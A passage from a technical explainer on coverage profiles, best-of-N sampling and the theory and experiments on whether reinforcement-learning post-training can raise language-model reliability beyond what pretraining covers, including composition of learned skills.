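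Cov_N = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

Despite the name, a lower value is better, because Cov_N measures what the model misses.

Suppose the reference solves a problem in three ways, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. A model gives the same three solutions with probabilities of 50%, 0.01% and 0.1%, and otherwise gets the problem wrong. The model underweights the solutions by factors of 1.8, 900 and 10, so Cov_10 is 10%, Cov_100 is 9% and Cov_1000 is zero. A thousand samples from the model have about a 10% chance of including the second solution, close to the reference's 9% chance of giving it in a single answer. A hundred samples have only a 1% chance.

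The uncovered share in the ceiling argument is a special case of Cov_N, in which the reference is the base model's own correct answers, in the proportions in which the model gives them. On a task with success rate p₀, the model underweights every correct answer by a factor of exactly 1/p₀. Cov_N is therefore the share of tasks with p₀ at or below 1/N, which is 1 − c when the threshold τ is 1/N. If Cov_1000 is 1%, the model has two nines of coverage (99%) at a budget of a thousand samples.

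Researchers usually can't compute the coverage profile of a real model, because they don't know the reference's probabilities. *TailSFT* (2026) uses pass@K at large K as a substitute.

### Why it controls best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. If the reward only marks answers right or wrong, the method succeeds whenever at least one of the N answers is right, so its success rate is pass@N.

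Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is sufficient for this method. Let the shortfall be the reference's success rate minus that of best-of-N. If Cov_M is at most one half, then for any small ε,

N ≥ 2M · ln(1/ε) guarantees a shortfall of at most Cov_M + ε

For an ε of 0.5%, N has to be about 11 times M. If Cov_M is also 0.5%, best-of-N then comes within one percentage point of the reference. Drawing more samples can make ε arbitrarily small, but Cov_M stays the same until M increases.

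Conversely, for any model and any reference, there is a reward for which the shortfall is at least half of Cov_2N. The proof uses a reward that accepts only the answers that the model gives at most 1/(2N) as often as the reference does. N samples from the model then include an accepted answer at most half as often as a single sample from the reference is accepted.

Good coverage is necessary for that worst-case reward, but it may not be necessary for others. For example, a reference might prove a theorem by induction half the time and by contradiction the other half, while a model only ever uses induction. The model's coverage profile is bad, but it proves the theorem every time. Chen and colleagues point out that when only the final answer counts, it is enough that the model doesn't underweight the reference's final answers, which is a weaker condition. A poor coverage profile over whole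 solutions therefore doesn't prove that a model will do badly on a particular benchmark.

The reference distribution also has to include successful answers to the task. Chen and colleagues use the distribution that produced the training data and assume that it does. If 10% of the data's answers to a prompt are correct, a model that misses 0.1% of the data might miss 1% of the correct answers, which loses one nine of coverage. If only 1% of the data's answers were correct, the model could lose two nines.

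### What the training loss guarantees

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −ln π̂(y|x) over the data. This equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π/π̂), plus a constant that depends only on the data. Cov_N is the probability that ln(π/π̂) is at least ln N, so it depends on the upper tail of that log-ratio's distribution, while the training loss depends on the mean.

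A small mean limits the tail. Chen and colleagues prove that, for N above e,

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1)

which means, roughly, that N ≈ exp(KL/ε) samples are enough for a shortfall of ε. Here KL is the divergence over a whole answer, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Drawing more samples is a very inefficient way to add nines of reliability. With a divergence of 1 nat, a shortfall of 10% takes e^10, or about 22,000, samples, and a shortfall of 1% takes e^100, or about 3 × 10^43. Reducing the divergence is far more efficient. With the number of samples fixed at 22,000, each tenfold cut in divergence adds one nine to the guarantee.

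Even these figures are optimistic for long answers, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token chain of thought has a divergence of 10 nats, so limiting the shortfall to 10% takes e^100 samples.

No better bound can be derived from the divergence alone. Suppose the data gives some answer 10% of the time and a model gives it 22,000 times less often. The model misses a tenth of the data at that scale, which is almost exactly what the bound allows for its divergence of about 0.9 nats. If real models do better than this, the reason must be how they learn.

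### Why coverage can improve faster than loss

Chen and colleagues begin with a toy case in which the only answers are "yes" and "no", and one answer in a thousand is "yes". A model learns the frequencies from 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that none of them is a "yes". The best fit to the data then gives "yes" a probability of zero, and the divergence is infinite because "yes" does sometimes occur.

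The model's coverage is still excellent. It misses one answer in a thousand, so Cov_N is 0.1% at every N, which amounts to three nines of coverage. If "yes" were more common, the examples would probably have included it. With probability 1 − δ, the missed share is at most about ln(1/δ)/n after n examples, so ten times as many examples add one nine to the guarantee. Sampling more from the model can't recover the answers it still misses, because their probability is zero.

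Their main theorem extends this to general models. It concerns the model that gives the training data the highest total probability, and assumes that the set of models under consideration includes the true data distribution. Up to constant factors, with high probability,

Cov_N ≤ A/(n · ln N) + B/n

where A measures how many meaningfully different models the set contains at fine precision and B does the same at very coarse precision. (The full statement also has a small error term for the precision.) Neither term contains the length of the answer directly, and a larger sampling budget shrinks the first term, though slowly. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 halves it.

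The proof relies on the log-likelihood a model loses when it gives a training example too little probability. If the model gives the example at most 1/N of its true probability, it loses at least ln N relative to the true distribution. A model that does this on a substantial share of the examples can't make up the loss elsewhere, so it can't be the best fit. Each such example counts once in the proof, however low its probability, whereas the divergence keeps growing as that probability falls.

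Chen and colleagues showed the difference between divergence and coverage by training small transformers to find paths through layered graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was valid. In another 5%, half of the layers offered two ways forward, and the right choice depended on a rule too hard to learn from the available data. A model that guesses on those graphs gives the right path too little probability, by a factor of 16 with 8 layers and 4,096 with 24. As expected, the final divergence grew in proportion to the number of layers, while the final coverage profile did not depend on it.

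For a simple model with d adjustable parameters trained on n examples, the theorem gives an uncovered share of roughly d/n, ignoring logarithms, so each tenfold increase in data adds about one nine of coverage. For a model with far more parameters than examples, the leading term falls only as 1/√n, so the same increase in data adds about half a nine. Both results are consistent with the idea that growing pretraining adds nines at a steady rate. But they are upper limits on the uncovered share, they apply to simplified models with fixed internal features, and they are stated in terms of examples rather than compute.

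Real training also doesn't find the exact best fit. It uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example or batch. Chen and colleagues prove that the dependence on answer length can return when the plain version of this method makes a single pass through the data. Rescaling each batch's update to a standard size removes this dependence. They speculate that Adam, a popular optimiser that does something similar, may have the same benefit.

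### When a lower loss means worse coverage

None of this guarantees that coverage improves at every step of training. In a second graph experiment, Chen and colleagues built a case in which coverage gets worse while the loss keeps improving.

Each graph had four valid paths, and the training data always used one of them. In 90% of the graphs, a rule based on odd and even node numbers picked the path, and in the other 10% the opposite rule did. Telling the two kinds of graph apart required a calculation that the model couldn't learn. After pretraining on a more even mixture, the model trained on this 90/10 mixture for 50,000 steps. Its divergence fell throughout. Its coverage profile improved until partway through, when the model had learned both rules about equally well, and then deteriorated as the model favoured the common rule.

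An idealised version makes the trade-off plain. Suppose one checkpoint follows each rule half the time and a later one follows the common rule 90% of the time:

| | Even split | 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence (nats) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| pass@1 | 50% | 82% |
| pass@10 | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The later checkpoint has lower loss and gives a better single answer, but with ten attempts it reaches 1.5 nines of reliability, while the earlier one reached three. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern after RLVR, but here ordinary next-token prediction produces it. So a base model can lose coverage before any reward-based training begins.

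The task was designed to cause this, but something similar happens in robotics. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained robot control policies to imitate demonstrations and ran each policy many times from the same starting position in a simulator. Pass@k peaked earlier in training for larger k, so late checkpoints often had better average success but worse coverage. Sun and colleagues also ran an early and a final checkpoint on a threading task, then retrained policies on the original demonstrations plus each checkpoint's successes. The policy retrained with the early checkpoint's successes reached 37.1% at pass@1 and 88.6% at pass@32, compared with 32.1% and 81.2% for the policy retrained with the final checkpoint's.

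The robot policies lost coverage because they had only 100 or 200 demonstrations per task and increasingly overfitted them. The graph model saw fresh examples in every batch, but lost coverage because it couldn't tell two kinds of problem apart. The second cause seems more relevant to large language models, which typically see most of their training text about once. Sun and colleagues also warn that large-k pass@k does not rank all checkpoints, and that it was informative mainly among those with similar average success.

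Chen and colleagues propose choosing checkpoints through a tournament that compares each one with every other on held-out examples. In each comparison, they count the examples to which the other checkpoint assigns at least N times as much probability. They keep the checkpoint whose highest count against any other is lowest. In the graph experiment, this method selected a model with better pass@N than the one with the lowest divergence. Whether pretraining loss predicts results after reinforcement learning in language models is a separate empirical question.

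### From best-of-N to reinforcement learning

The coverage described by the theorem falls well short of reliability. Best-of-N needs a checker every time the system answers, and a customer-service agent usually doesn't have one. Reinforcement learning is supposed to remove that need by making the first answer as good as the best of many. The theorem doesn't address whether it can, so it supports the idea that next-token prediction creates coverage but not the lift premise.

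The theorem also applies to any training that maximises the probability of example answers, not only pretraining. Chen and colleagues say their set-up is closer in spirit to supervised fine-tuning, since it splits each example into a prompt and a response. A developer who trains a model on good worked solutions after pretraining gets the same kind of guarantee.

Chen and colleagues say that whether reinforcement learning needs coverage at all is less well understood, and that the minimal conditions are unclear. Experiments that manipulate coverage suggest that it does. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models without coverage failed to learn from a sparse reward. Several theorems address parts of the question, and they prove quite different ceilings.

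### Preserved support

Wu and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which training raises the expected reward on one question and pays a penalty for moving away from the base model q. The exact solution is

π(y|x) ∝ q(y|x) · e^(βR)

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β sets how strongly the reward counts. Every correct answer gains by the same factor. Nothing with zero probability can become possible, and the correct answers keep their proportions relative to one another.

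The theorem proves a ceiling only for answers with zero probability, which hardly ever matters because a softmax gives every permitted string a positive probability. For other answers, the formula allows large gains, raising a success rate of 0.03% to 99.9% when β is about 15. Wu and colleagues also show that pass@k can never fall under this idealised update, at any k. Yet in their measurements of real models, losses outnumbered gains in every overall comparison. ProRL-1.5B-v2, for example, gained 48 questions and lost 175. The shrinkage must therefore come from something the idealised update leaves out, such as limited sampling or weights that different questions share.

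A harder limit returns when sampling is limited. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) considers training on a stored set of answers from the base model. If the set contains no correct answer, even a perfect optimiser with the right weights can't recover one, and more passes through the set don't help. Drawing more answers helps only by raising the chance that a correct one appears. The limit therefore comes from the sampling budget, as in the ceiling argument.

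### The price of a hidden answer

In the framework of Foster and colleagues, better exploration reduces the number of reward checks needed to find a rare answer, but not the number of samples.

The proof uses a problem in which only one of many possible answers has a high reward. The base model rarely gives that answer, and an adjusted version of the model also rarely gives it unless the adjustment points in almost exactly the right direction. An algorithm can either try directions blindly, which takes exponentially many attempts in the number of features, or sample from the base model until the answer appears.

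The paper also gives an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit. It samples many answers but sends one to the checker only if its features differ enough from those of answers already checked. The finished system answers by drawing repeatedly from the base model and filtering the draws, so if the ideal policy gives an answer a thousand times the probability that the base model does, a single response can take about a thousand draws. The system becomes reliable by spending extra compute on every answer, which is not quite what developers want from post-training.

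Foster and colleagues establish a ceiling on what post-training can reach with a feasible amount of compute, for models in which only a final linear layer changes. Their measure is stricter than the coverage profile, Cov_N, because it takes the worst ratio over all prompts and answers. A single prompt that the base model almost never answers correctly makes their measure very large, while Cov_N would count that prompt as a small missing share.

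### A theorem with nines in it

The result closest to the full ceiling argument comes from Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. Unlike the others, it includes the final success rate. They study linear models that write an answer token by token, with exactly one correct answer per prompt, and assume that the correct token always beats the alternatives by some margin γ under the right weights. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, a form of policy gradient (the family of methods that includes GRPO) can raise that to 1 − ε with about

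(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward checks, ignoring logarithms. This is the lift premise as a theorem, in a simple setting.

With α = 0.001 and the common factor of 1/γ² left out, reaching one nine takes 1,010 checks, two takes 1,100, three takes 2,000 and four takes 11,000. At first, nearly all the checks go to finding the answer. Past three nines, most go to becoming consistent, and each further nine takes about ten times as many checks. Poor coverage is therefore only one reason why reaching more nines might take many checks.

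Across many prompts, the amount of post-training needed depends on the prompts that the base model handles worst. To bring the average error down to ε, α has to be the base model's success probability at the bottom ε of prompts. For 99.9% reliability, that means the hardest 0.1%. If the base model does no better there than random guessing, and an answer has 20 tokens with 10 options each, 1/α becomes 10^20. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm that learns only from checks on complete answers can do substantially better.

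The paper also proves a matching limit on pretraining. A base model trained on n labelled examples can reach an error of about 1/(γ²n). In the worst case, getting substantially below that error with rewards for complete answers takes exponentially many checks, while ten times as many pretraining examples cut the error by a factor of ten, which adds a nine to reliability. In that case, pretraining would determine how fast reliability improves.

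That result covers the worst case, so the lower bounds show that some collection of tasks behaves this way, but not that mathematics or programming does. In real tasks, learning from easy problems may help with hard ones, which the ceiling argument rules out. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu offer one comparison using a real model. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B gave correct answers a higher probability than its base version did on most problems, but on their lowest-scoring problems both had an estimated success rate of zero. This is consistent with a ceiling, though the estimate comes from a limited number of samples.

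### Rewards for each step

The search needs exponentially many checks because the checker judges only complete answers. If it can confirm after each token that the answer is right so far, the model can find the first correct token, keep it, and then search for the second. In the 20-token example, this lowers Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's bound from on the order of 10^20 checks to on the order of 200, again leaving out logarithms and the margin. Foster and colleagues prove a related result for step-by-step exploration, under the added assumption that an ordinary token-by-token model can represent the ideal policy. If a base model underweights the right choice by a factor of two at each of 20 steps, it underweights the whole answer by a factor of about a million, but a step-by-step search has to make up only a factor of two at each step.

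Coverage of individual steps is much easier to achieve than coverage of whole answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 1,000-token answer, a model that guessed at random would need about 100 million checks, while one that gave every correct next token at least a 1% chance would need about 100,000. The difficulty is finding a checker that can recognise a correct partial answer. A test suite can rarely do that for half a program.

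## Adding and removing coverage by hand

A proof can assume whatever coverage it needs in the base model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues adjusted the coverage of real models in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model to make one target response more or less likely, then ran the same reinforcement learning on every version.

### One sentence, twelve starting points

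The target was the line from *Forrest Gump* about life and a box of chocolates. To raise its probability, Clay and colleagues fine-tuned each of four models on a mixture of 20% this line and 80% other film quotations. To suppress it, they trained each model to make the line as unlikely as possible. They also kept an unmodified version of each. The main experiment used a sparse reward. A response containing the exact line earned 1, less a penalty for extra text, and any other response earned 0.

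The table gives each model's chance of producing the line, measured on 10,000 samples. One column comes from a second experiment, in which a dense reward gave credit for coming close.

| Model | Unmodified, before RL | After sparse reward | After dense reward | Raised, before RL | After sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
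| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

All four suppressed models started at 0% and stayed there. So did the unmodified Qwen3-8B, although the same network reached 100% after fine-tuning on the line. This is good evidence for the signal premise under a sparse reward. Practitioners also run into this failure by accident. *What Broke & Why* describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model failed every attempt.

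The experiment also measures reliability directly, which few studies in this debate do. Qwen2-7B went from 3.5% to 99.9%, or three nines, with only a right-or-wrong check. This supports the lift premise, though on one very easy task. But extra coverage did not lead to higher final reliability. The version of Qwen2-7B that started at 28.75% finished slightly lower, at 99.6%. The versions of the two smallest models with raised coverage also started well above 3.5%, but finished at only 1.9 and 1.1 nines.

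The largest model, Qwen3-8B, never produced the line in 10,000 samples, while Qwen3-1.7B produced it about once in 200. More pretraining may improve coverage on average, but it doesn't guarantee coverage of a particular response.

### One competition problem

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment on a problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

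12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). One factor gives 67 pairs and the other gives 51, but both include (0, 0), so the answer is 117.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model, answered correctly in 3.92% of 128 samples. Reinforcement learning with a sparse reward raised that to only 10.2%. Fine-tuning the model on the correct answer before reinforcement learning raised the starting rate to 26.6%, and training with the same sparse reward then raised it to 85.9%.

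For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter model judged each solution against five milestones, from setting up the factorisation to subtracting the pair counted twice. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and the correct final answer was worth 1. Later milestones were worth more so that the reward favoured continuing the solution over stopping after the easy steps. With this reward, the unmodified model reached 92.2%, slightly above the version that had seen the answer.

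### Did the dense reward teach something new?

Clay and colleagues' successful cases don't support their conclusion that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour with "vanishing support" in the base model, because the models already covered their targets by the standard that Yue and colleagues used. A model that solves the AIME problem 3.92% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Qwen3-1.7B, which produces the film line 0.48% of the time, has a 99.3% chance of producing it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

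The dense reward failed on models with no measured coverage, which are the better test. Qwen3-8B stayed at 0% on the film line, and every suppressed model stayed at 0% on its target.

On the AIME problem, the suppressed model's average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the right answer, 117, in 128 samples. The five milestones add up to 0.6, and the answer 118, which a solver gets by counting (0, 0) twice, also receives exactly 0.6. The model had probably relearned nearly everything except writing 117. Writing it would have added 0.4 to the reward, but the model had to sample it first, and the dense reward gave no more guidance on that last step than the ordinary reward did.

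Suppression is admittedly an odd way to imitate ignorance. A model that has never learned a fact doesn't usually avoid it, whereas these models had been trained to avoid the target. The training objective also penalised movement away from the starting model, which presumably made recovery harder. The unmodified Qwen3-8B escapes this objection, but its dense reward may have been nearly flat. That reward was

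1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer text)

where the edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the target. The target has 68 characters, so a rambling response of 680 characters can earn at most 0.1, however close part of it comes. A better reward might have rescued Qwen3-8B.

The experiments refute one strong claim, that post-training cannot solve a task on which sparse-reward training stalls. On the AIME problem, the same model stalled at 10.2% with one reward and reached 92.2% with another, so the lower figure was a limit of the training recipe. The experiments do not refute Yue and colleagues' claim, since the starting model already covered the problem.

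Partial credit can also make the final gains in reliability harder to reach. A response with one wrong letter in the film line earns about 98.5% of the full edit-distance reward, so correcting the letter adds little. Clay and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on the line ended up less exact with the dense reward than with the sparse one. One obvious remedy is to add a large bonus for complete success, as the AIME reward did.

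### Where the partial credit comes from

Whether a dense reward can get past missing coverage seems to depend on where the reward's information comes from. The most favourable case is a checker that has the correct answer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu trained a small linear model to write answers of 128 tokens, with 32 options for each token. On four of 32 kinds of prompt, the base model gave the correct answer a probability below 10^−12. After 4,000 steps of training on complete answers, all four probabilities were still near zero. When the checker confirmed each token, the average probability of a correct answer on those prompts rose.

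This is an exception to the ceiling, since nobody could have found those answers by sampling whole responses. But a checker that confirms every correct token reveals the answer one token at a time. A reward this informative is close to a worked solution, and a developer who can build it could probably use supervised fine-tuning instead. Clay and colleagues' milestones were less explicit, but they too came from people who knew how to solve the problem.

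Many dense rewards have no such outside source. They are computed by splitting a solution into steps, sampling several continuations from the end of each step, and crediting the step if it raises the share of continuations that succeed. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a task that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved. The model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, to a given tip. Every continuation failed, so no step raised the success rate and the reward was always zero. The same method worked on a smaller graph, which the model solved about 20% of the time at the start.

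Prakash and Buvanesh then generated the continuations with stronger models that solved the large graph about 65% and 85% of the time. The step credits were now nonzero in roughly half of cases, but the trained model still never solved the task, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger models continued from partial solutions in ways that the weaker model couldn't follow. Training did work when they mixed in smaller graphs of suitable difficulty and used an ordinary sparse reward.

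Dense rewards can take a lot of compute even when the model has coverage. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on competition mathematics, comparing plain GRPO with a dense reward that scored steps by sampling four continuations from each of five points in a solution. After the same number of updates, the dense reward led by 1.5 percentage points, but the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, plain GRPO made 584 updates, compared with 50 for the dense reward, and finished 14.3 points ahead. With the same training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead.

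Using a single continuation at each point narrowed these gaps to 6.8 and 2.2 points. The comparison covers problems that the model could sometimes solve, so a dense reward could still be worthwhile where the model would learn nothing from plain GRPO. The comparison suggests that developers should use dense rewards sparingly, and only if the partial credit provides information that the model's own successes don't.

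### Setting coverage in the pretraining data

Clay and colleagues changed coverage after pretraining, whereas Zhang, Neubig and Yue changed it in the pretraining corpus in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Zhang and colleagues trained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems. One kind of story appeared in problems of 2 to 20 operations. A second kind appeared only in the simplest problems, and the researchers varied how often it appeared. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on both kinds equally, at every level of difficulty.

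When the second kind of story made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to it. At 1%, the trained model could solve even 20-operation problems in that kind of story. So the base model needed enough exposure to the second kind of story, but that exposure didn't have to include hard examples.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) give the most precise answer in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They built short text puzzles in which an obstacle, such as a locked chest, blocks the way out of a room. A key and a hammer lie beside the chest. The key normally works 80% of the time, but in a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. The player sees the same message whenever the key fails, so they have to judge when to give up on it.

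If 5% of locks have changed, the chance that this one has, after k failures of the key, is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

This is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The hammer is the better choice above about 44%, so a good player tries the key twice and then switches.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues pretrained models of 10.7 million parameters entirely on 9 million games generated by scripted players. One player switched tools as often as the evidence warranted. Another kept using the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to help in the games used for reinforcement learning. By changing the mix of players, the researchers varied how often the corpus showed a timely switch, from 1 in 23 of the decisions made after two failures to 1 in 23,000. They then trained the models with GRPO, using a sparse reward for leaving the room in time.

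When the switch was common enough, reinforcement learning taught the models to use it at the right moment, but this failed in all 90 runs where the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions. Training even reduced the small probability that the base model had given the switch by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

Between these extremes, the result was nearly all or nothing. The world had nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the rules, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failure. The no-spillover premise is therefore false in this world.

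### Counting successful groups

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found a number, computed before reinforcement learning starts, that predicts which runs will learn. Let q_i be the base model's chance of switching in time and winning in one attempt at problem i. If the run shows each problem r times and samples N attempts each time, the expected number of groups that contain such a win is

D = Σ r · [1 − (1 − q_i)^N]

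In a fit to 400 runs, a run with about 35 expected successful groups had a 50% chance of learning. The chance was about 10% with 10 expected successful groups and about 90% with 80.

The count explains why large groups did badly when the total number of attempts was fixed. With groups of 4 or 16, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch. With groups of 256 on 400 problems, only 1 of 10 did. The lock had changed in about 20 of those 400 problems, so switching could win in at most about 20 groups, however many attempts each contained. When the same 400 problems were shown eight times, all 10 runs learned to switch.

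It also explains the 90 failures, in which the switch was too rare to be learned within the original training budget. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues increased that budget four- and eightfold for the case where the switch appeared in 1 in 232 decisions. The count predicted that 15.1 of 20 runs would learn it, and 15 did. For a switch ten times rarer, the count implies that an even chance of learning would require about 40 times the original budget.

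This changes the threshold in the ceiling argument, which treats each task separately. A skill has to succeed often enough in total across all the problems that use it. In the run in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, a problem with a success rate of 0.1% would produce only about 0.03 successful groups on average, but about 1,250 such problems that all depended on one skill would together produce 35. Nobody has shown that the figure of 35 applies to that model, and real problems don't sort neatly into skills. Still, measuring coverage task by task could badly understate what a model can learn from a large and varied training set.

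### Luck near the threshold

At 35 expected groups, two runs with the same settings have an even chance of ending differently. A developer who tries only once might conclude from a failure that the base model lacks the skill, or credit the algorithm for a success. Clay and colleagues report one figure for each condition. The sparse reward took their models from 3.52% to 99.9% on the film line, but only from 3.92% to 10.2% on the AIME problem. The difference may come from the tasks or the models, but some of it could be luck.

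Restarting from scratch is a poor response to an unlucky run. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues divided a fixed budget among one, two, four or eight fresh starts, and at least one attempt learned the switch in 9, 7, 5 and 3 cases out of ten, respectively. Each restart lost the progress the model had made towards its first successes. Continuing a failed run instead worked in 21 of 30 cases.

The figure of 35 depends on the training recipe. Lower learning rates, or a simpler optimiser, raised the number of successful groups needed by a factor of two to three. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, raised it by about half. When the researchers left one recipe out and predicted its figure from the others, the prediction worked for settings between those already fitted. It failed for lower learning rates and for new model sizes, although size made no detectable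 difference between 1.3 and 85 million parameters. They also tried a real 7-billion-parameter language model, but it couldn't play whole games reliably enough to be trained.

The definition of success is also lenient, since a run qualifies as having learned if the probability of switching rises by more than 5 percentage points on most of the rules. The count therefore predicts whether learning starts, but it is of little use for predicting whether a model will reach 99% or 99.9%.

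### More rollouts and repeated prompts in language models

If the ceiling depends on the rollout budget, giving a real model more rollouts should sometimes raise it. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt. Its mathematics scores rose again with 512 rollouts per prompt but fell with 16.

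The number of successful groups can't be the whole explanation. For a problem with a success rate of 0.1%, one group of 512 gives 0.40 expected successful groups, and the same rollouts split into groups of 16 give 0.51. Liu and colleagues offer another reason. An update can take probability away from correct tokens that the model didn't happen to sample, and the expected size of this effect for a token with probability p depends on

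p²(1 − p)^N

which shrinks as N grows. Larger groups may therefore protect correct answers that smaller groups would damage.

Giving every prompt hundreds of rollouts would be wasteful. *Knapsack RL* (2025) calculates that a prompt with a 1% success rate needs 229 rollouts for a 90% chance of a useful gradient, while one with a 50% success rate needs three on average. It proposes allocating the budget unevenly, so that hard prompts get more rollouts.

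Repeating prompts takes less work than collecting new ones, and in the puzzle world it helped more than expected from the count. With the number of groups held fixed, 6 of 10 runs learned when each problem appeared once, and all 10 did when each appeared 32 times. Practice on a problem raised the chance of success the next time it appeared. The evidence from language models is more modest. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) held total training data fixed and found that moderate repetition worked well. Baroian and Berger (2026), in *Prompt Replay*, reused prompts that the model solved about half the time. Accuracy rose faster at first than with ordinary training but ended at the same level, which they attribute to reusing prompts too aggressively.

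More training signal doesn't always improve performance, either. *Why2Speak* (2026), which trains models that must sometimes abstain from acting, reports a run in which about 15 of every 16 groups had identical rewards and so provided no training signal. Raising the sampling temperature and doubling the group size cut that to about 3 in 16, and the run also continued for longer, but performance on held-out examples stayed in the same range.

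## Combining skills the model already has

More rollouts help only if some of them succeed, and so far success has meant producing a complete correct solution. A model can fail to produce one even though it can carry out every step. Under the ceiling argument, such a task would count as uncovered. But if post-training can teach a model to combine skills it already has, pretraining has to supply only the individual skills, which are far fewer than their combinations. For example, 25 ways of altering a piece of text give 625 two-step sequences and 390,625 four-step sequences.

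### Learning f(g(x))

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 25 functions that alter a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not guess what they did. (The 2026 study of overtraining is a separate paper whose first two authors have the same surnames.)

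In the first stage, the model saw the code of one function at a time and worked out its output for various strings. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these examples, so that it had to remember what each function did. In the second stage, the model trained on nested problems such as func_2(func_16(x)) without seeing the code, and was rewarded only for the right output. These problems used some of the 25 functions and the test problems used the others, so memorising particular pairs would not have helped.

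One control run used reinforcement learning on single functions only. The model then solved about 90% of new single-function problems. At 90% accuracy per function, applying that skill twice in a row would solve about 81% of two-function problems, but the model solved fewer than 25%, and almost none with three or more functions. In most of its failures on three-function problems, it ignored the nesting altogether.

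After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, the model solved 64% of new ones. Its success rate rose from about 5% to nearly 30% on problems with three functions and from about 1% to 15% on those with four, although it had never trained on more than two. Its most common mistake was now applying a single function incorrectly.

On five-function problems, the gain also grew with more attempts. A model trained on a mixture of one- and two-function problems led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt per problem and by about 25 points with 1,024. The larger lead amounts to about 64 of the 256 test problems at that level. This is expansion by the standard Yue and colleagues used. On one- and two-function problems, where the starting model did well given enough attempts, the gap shrank with more attempts, much as it had in their experiments.

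Training on compositions was not enough by itself. In another control, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on the same two-function problems using rejection fine-tuning, in which the model samples solutions and then learns to imitate the correct ones. It scored only 15% on problems combining two functions and never more than 2.6% on problems combining three.

These results are consistent with the signal premise. The starting model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, and the training algorithm discarded any problem on which all 16 rollouts failed. But the results contradict the no-spillover premise, because the model learned from rewards on two-function problems to solve five-function problems that it had hardly ever solved before.

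The skill also transferred to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. A model fine-tuned on the basics of both tasks solved about 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. Further reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and adding two-function string problems raised it to 35%. Neither run included Countdown problems. With four numbers, the best model solved only about 6%.

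A model with the same string training but no Countdown fine-tuning failed completely. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model needs a task's basic skills before it can combine them. But Llama could presumably already do arithmetic, so the Countdown fine-tuning may mainly have taught it how to write out a search.

### Practising one skill at a time

*OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the models still mostly failed on problems that needed two of them together. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to the training problems, none of which rewarded a model for combining skills. When they trained a model on single functions, it failed in the same way.

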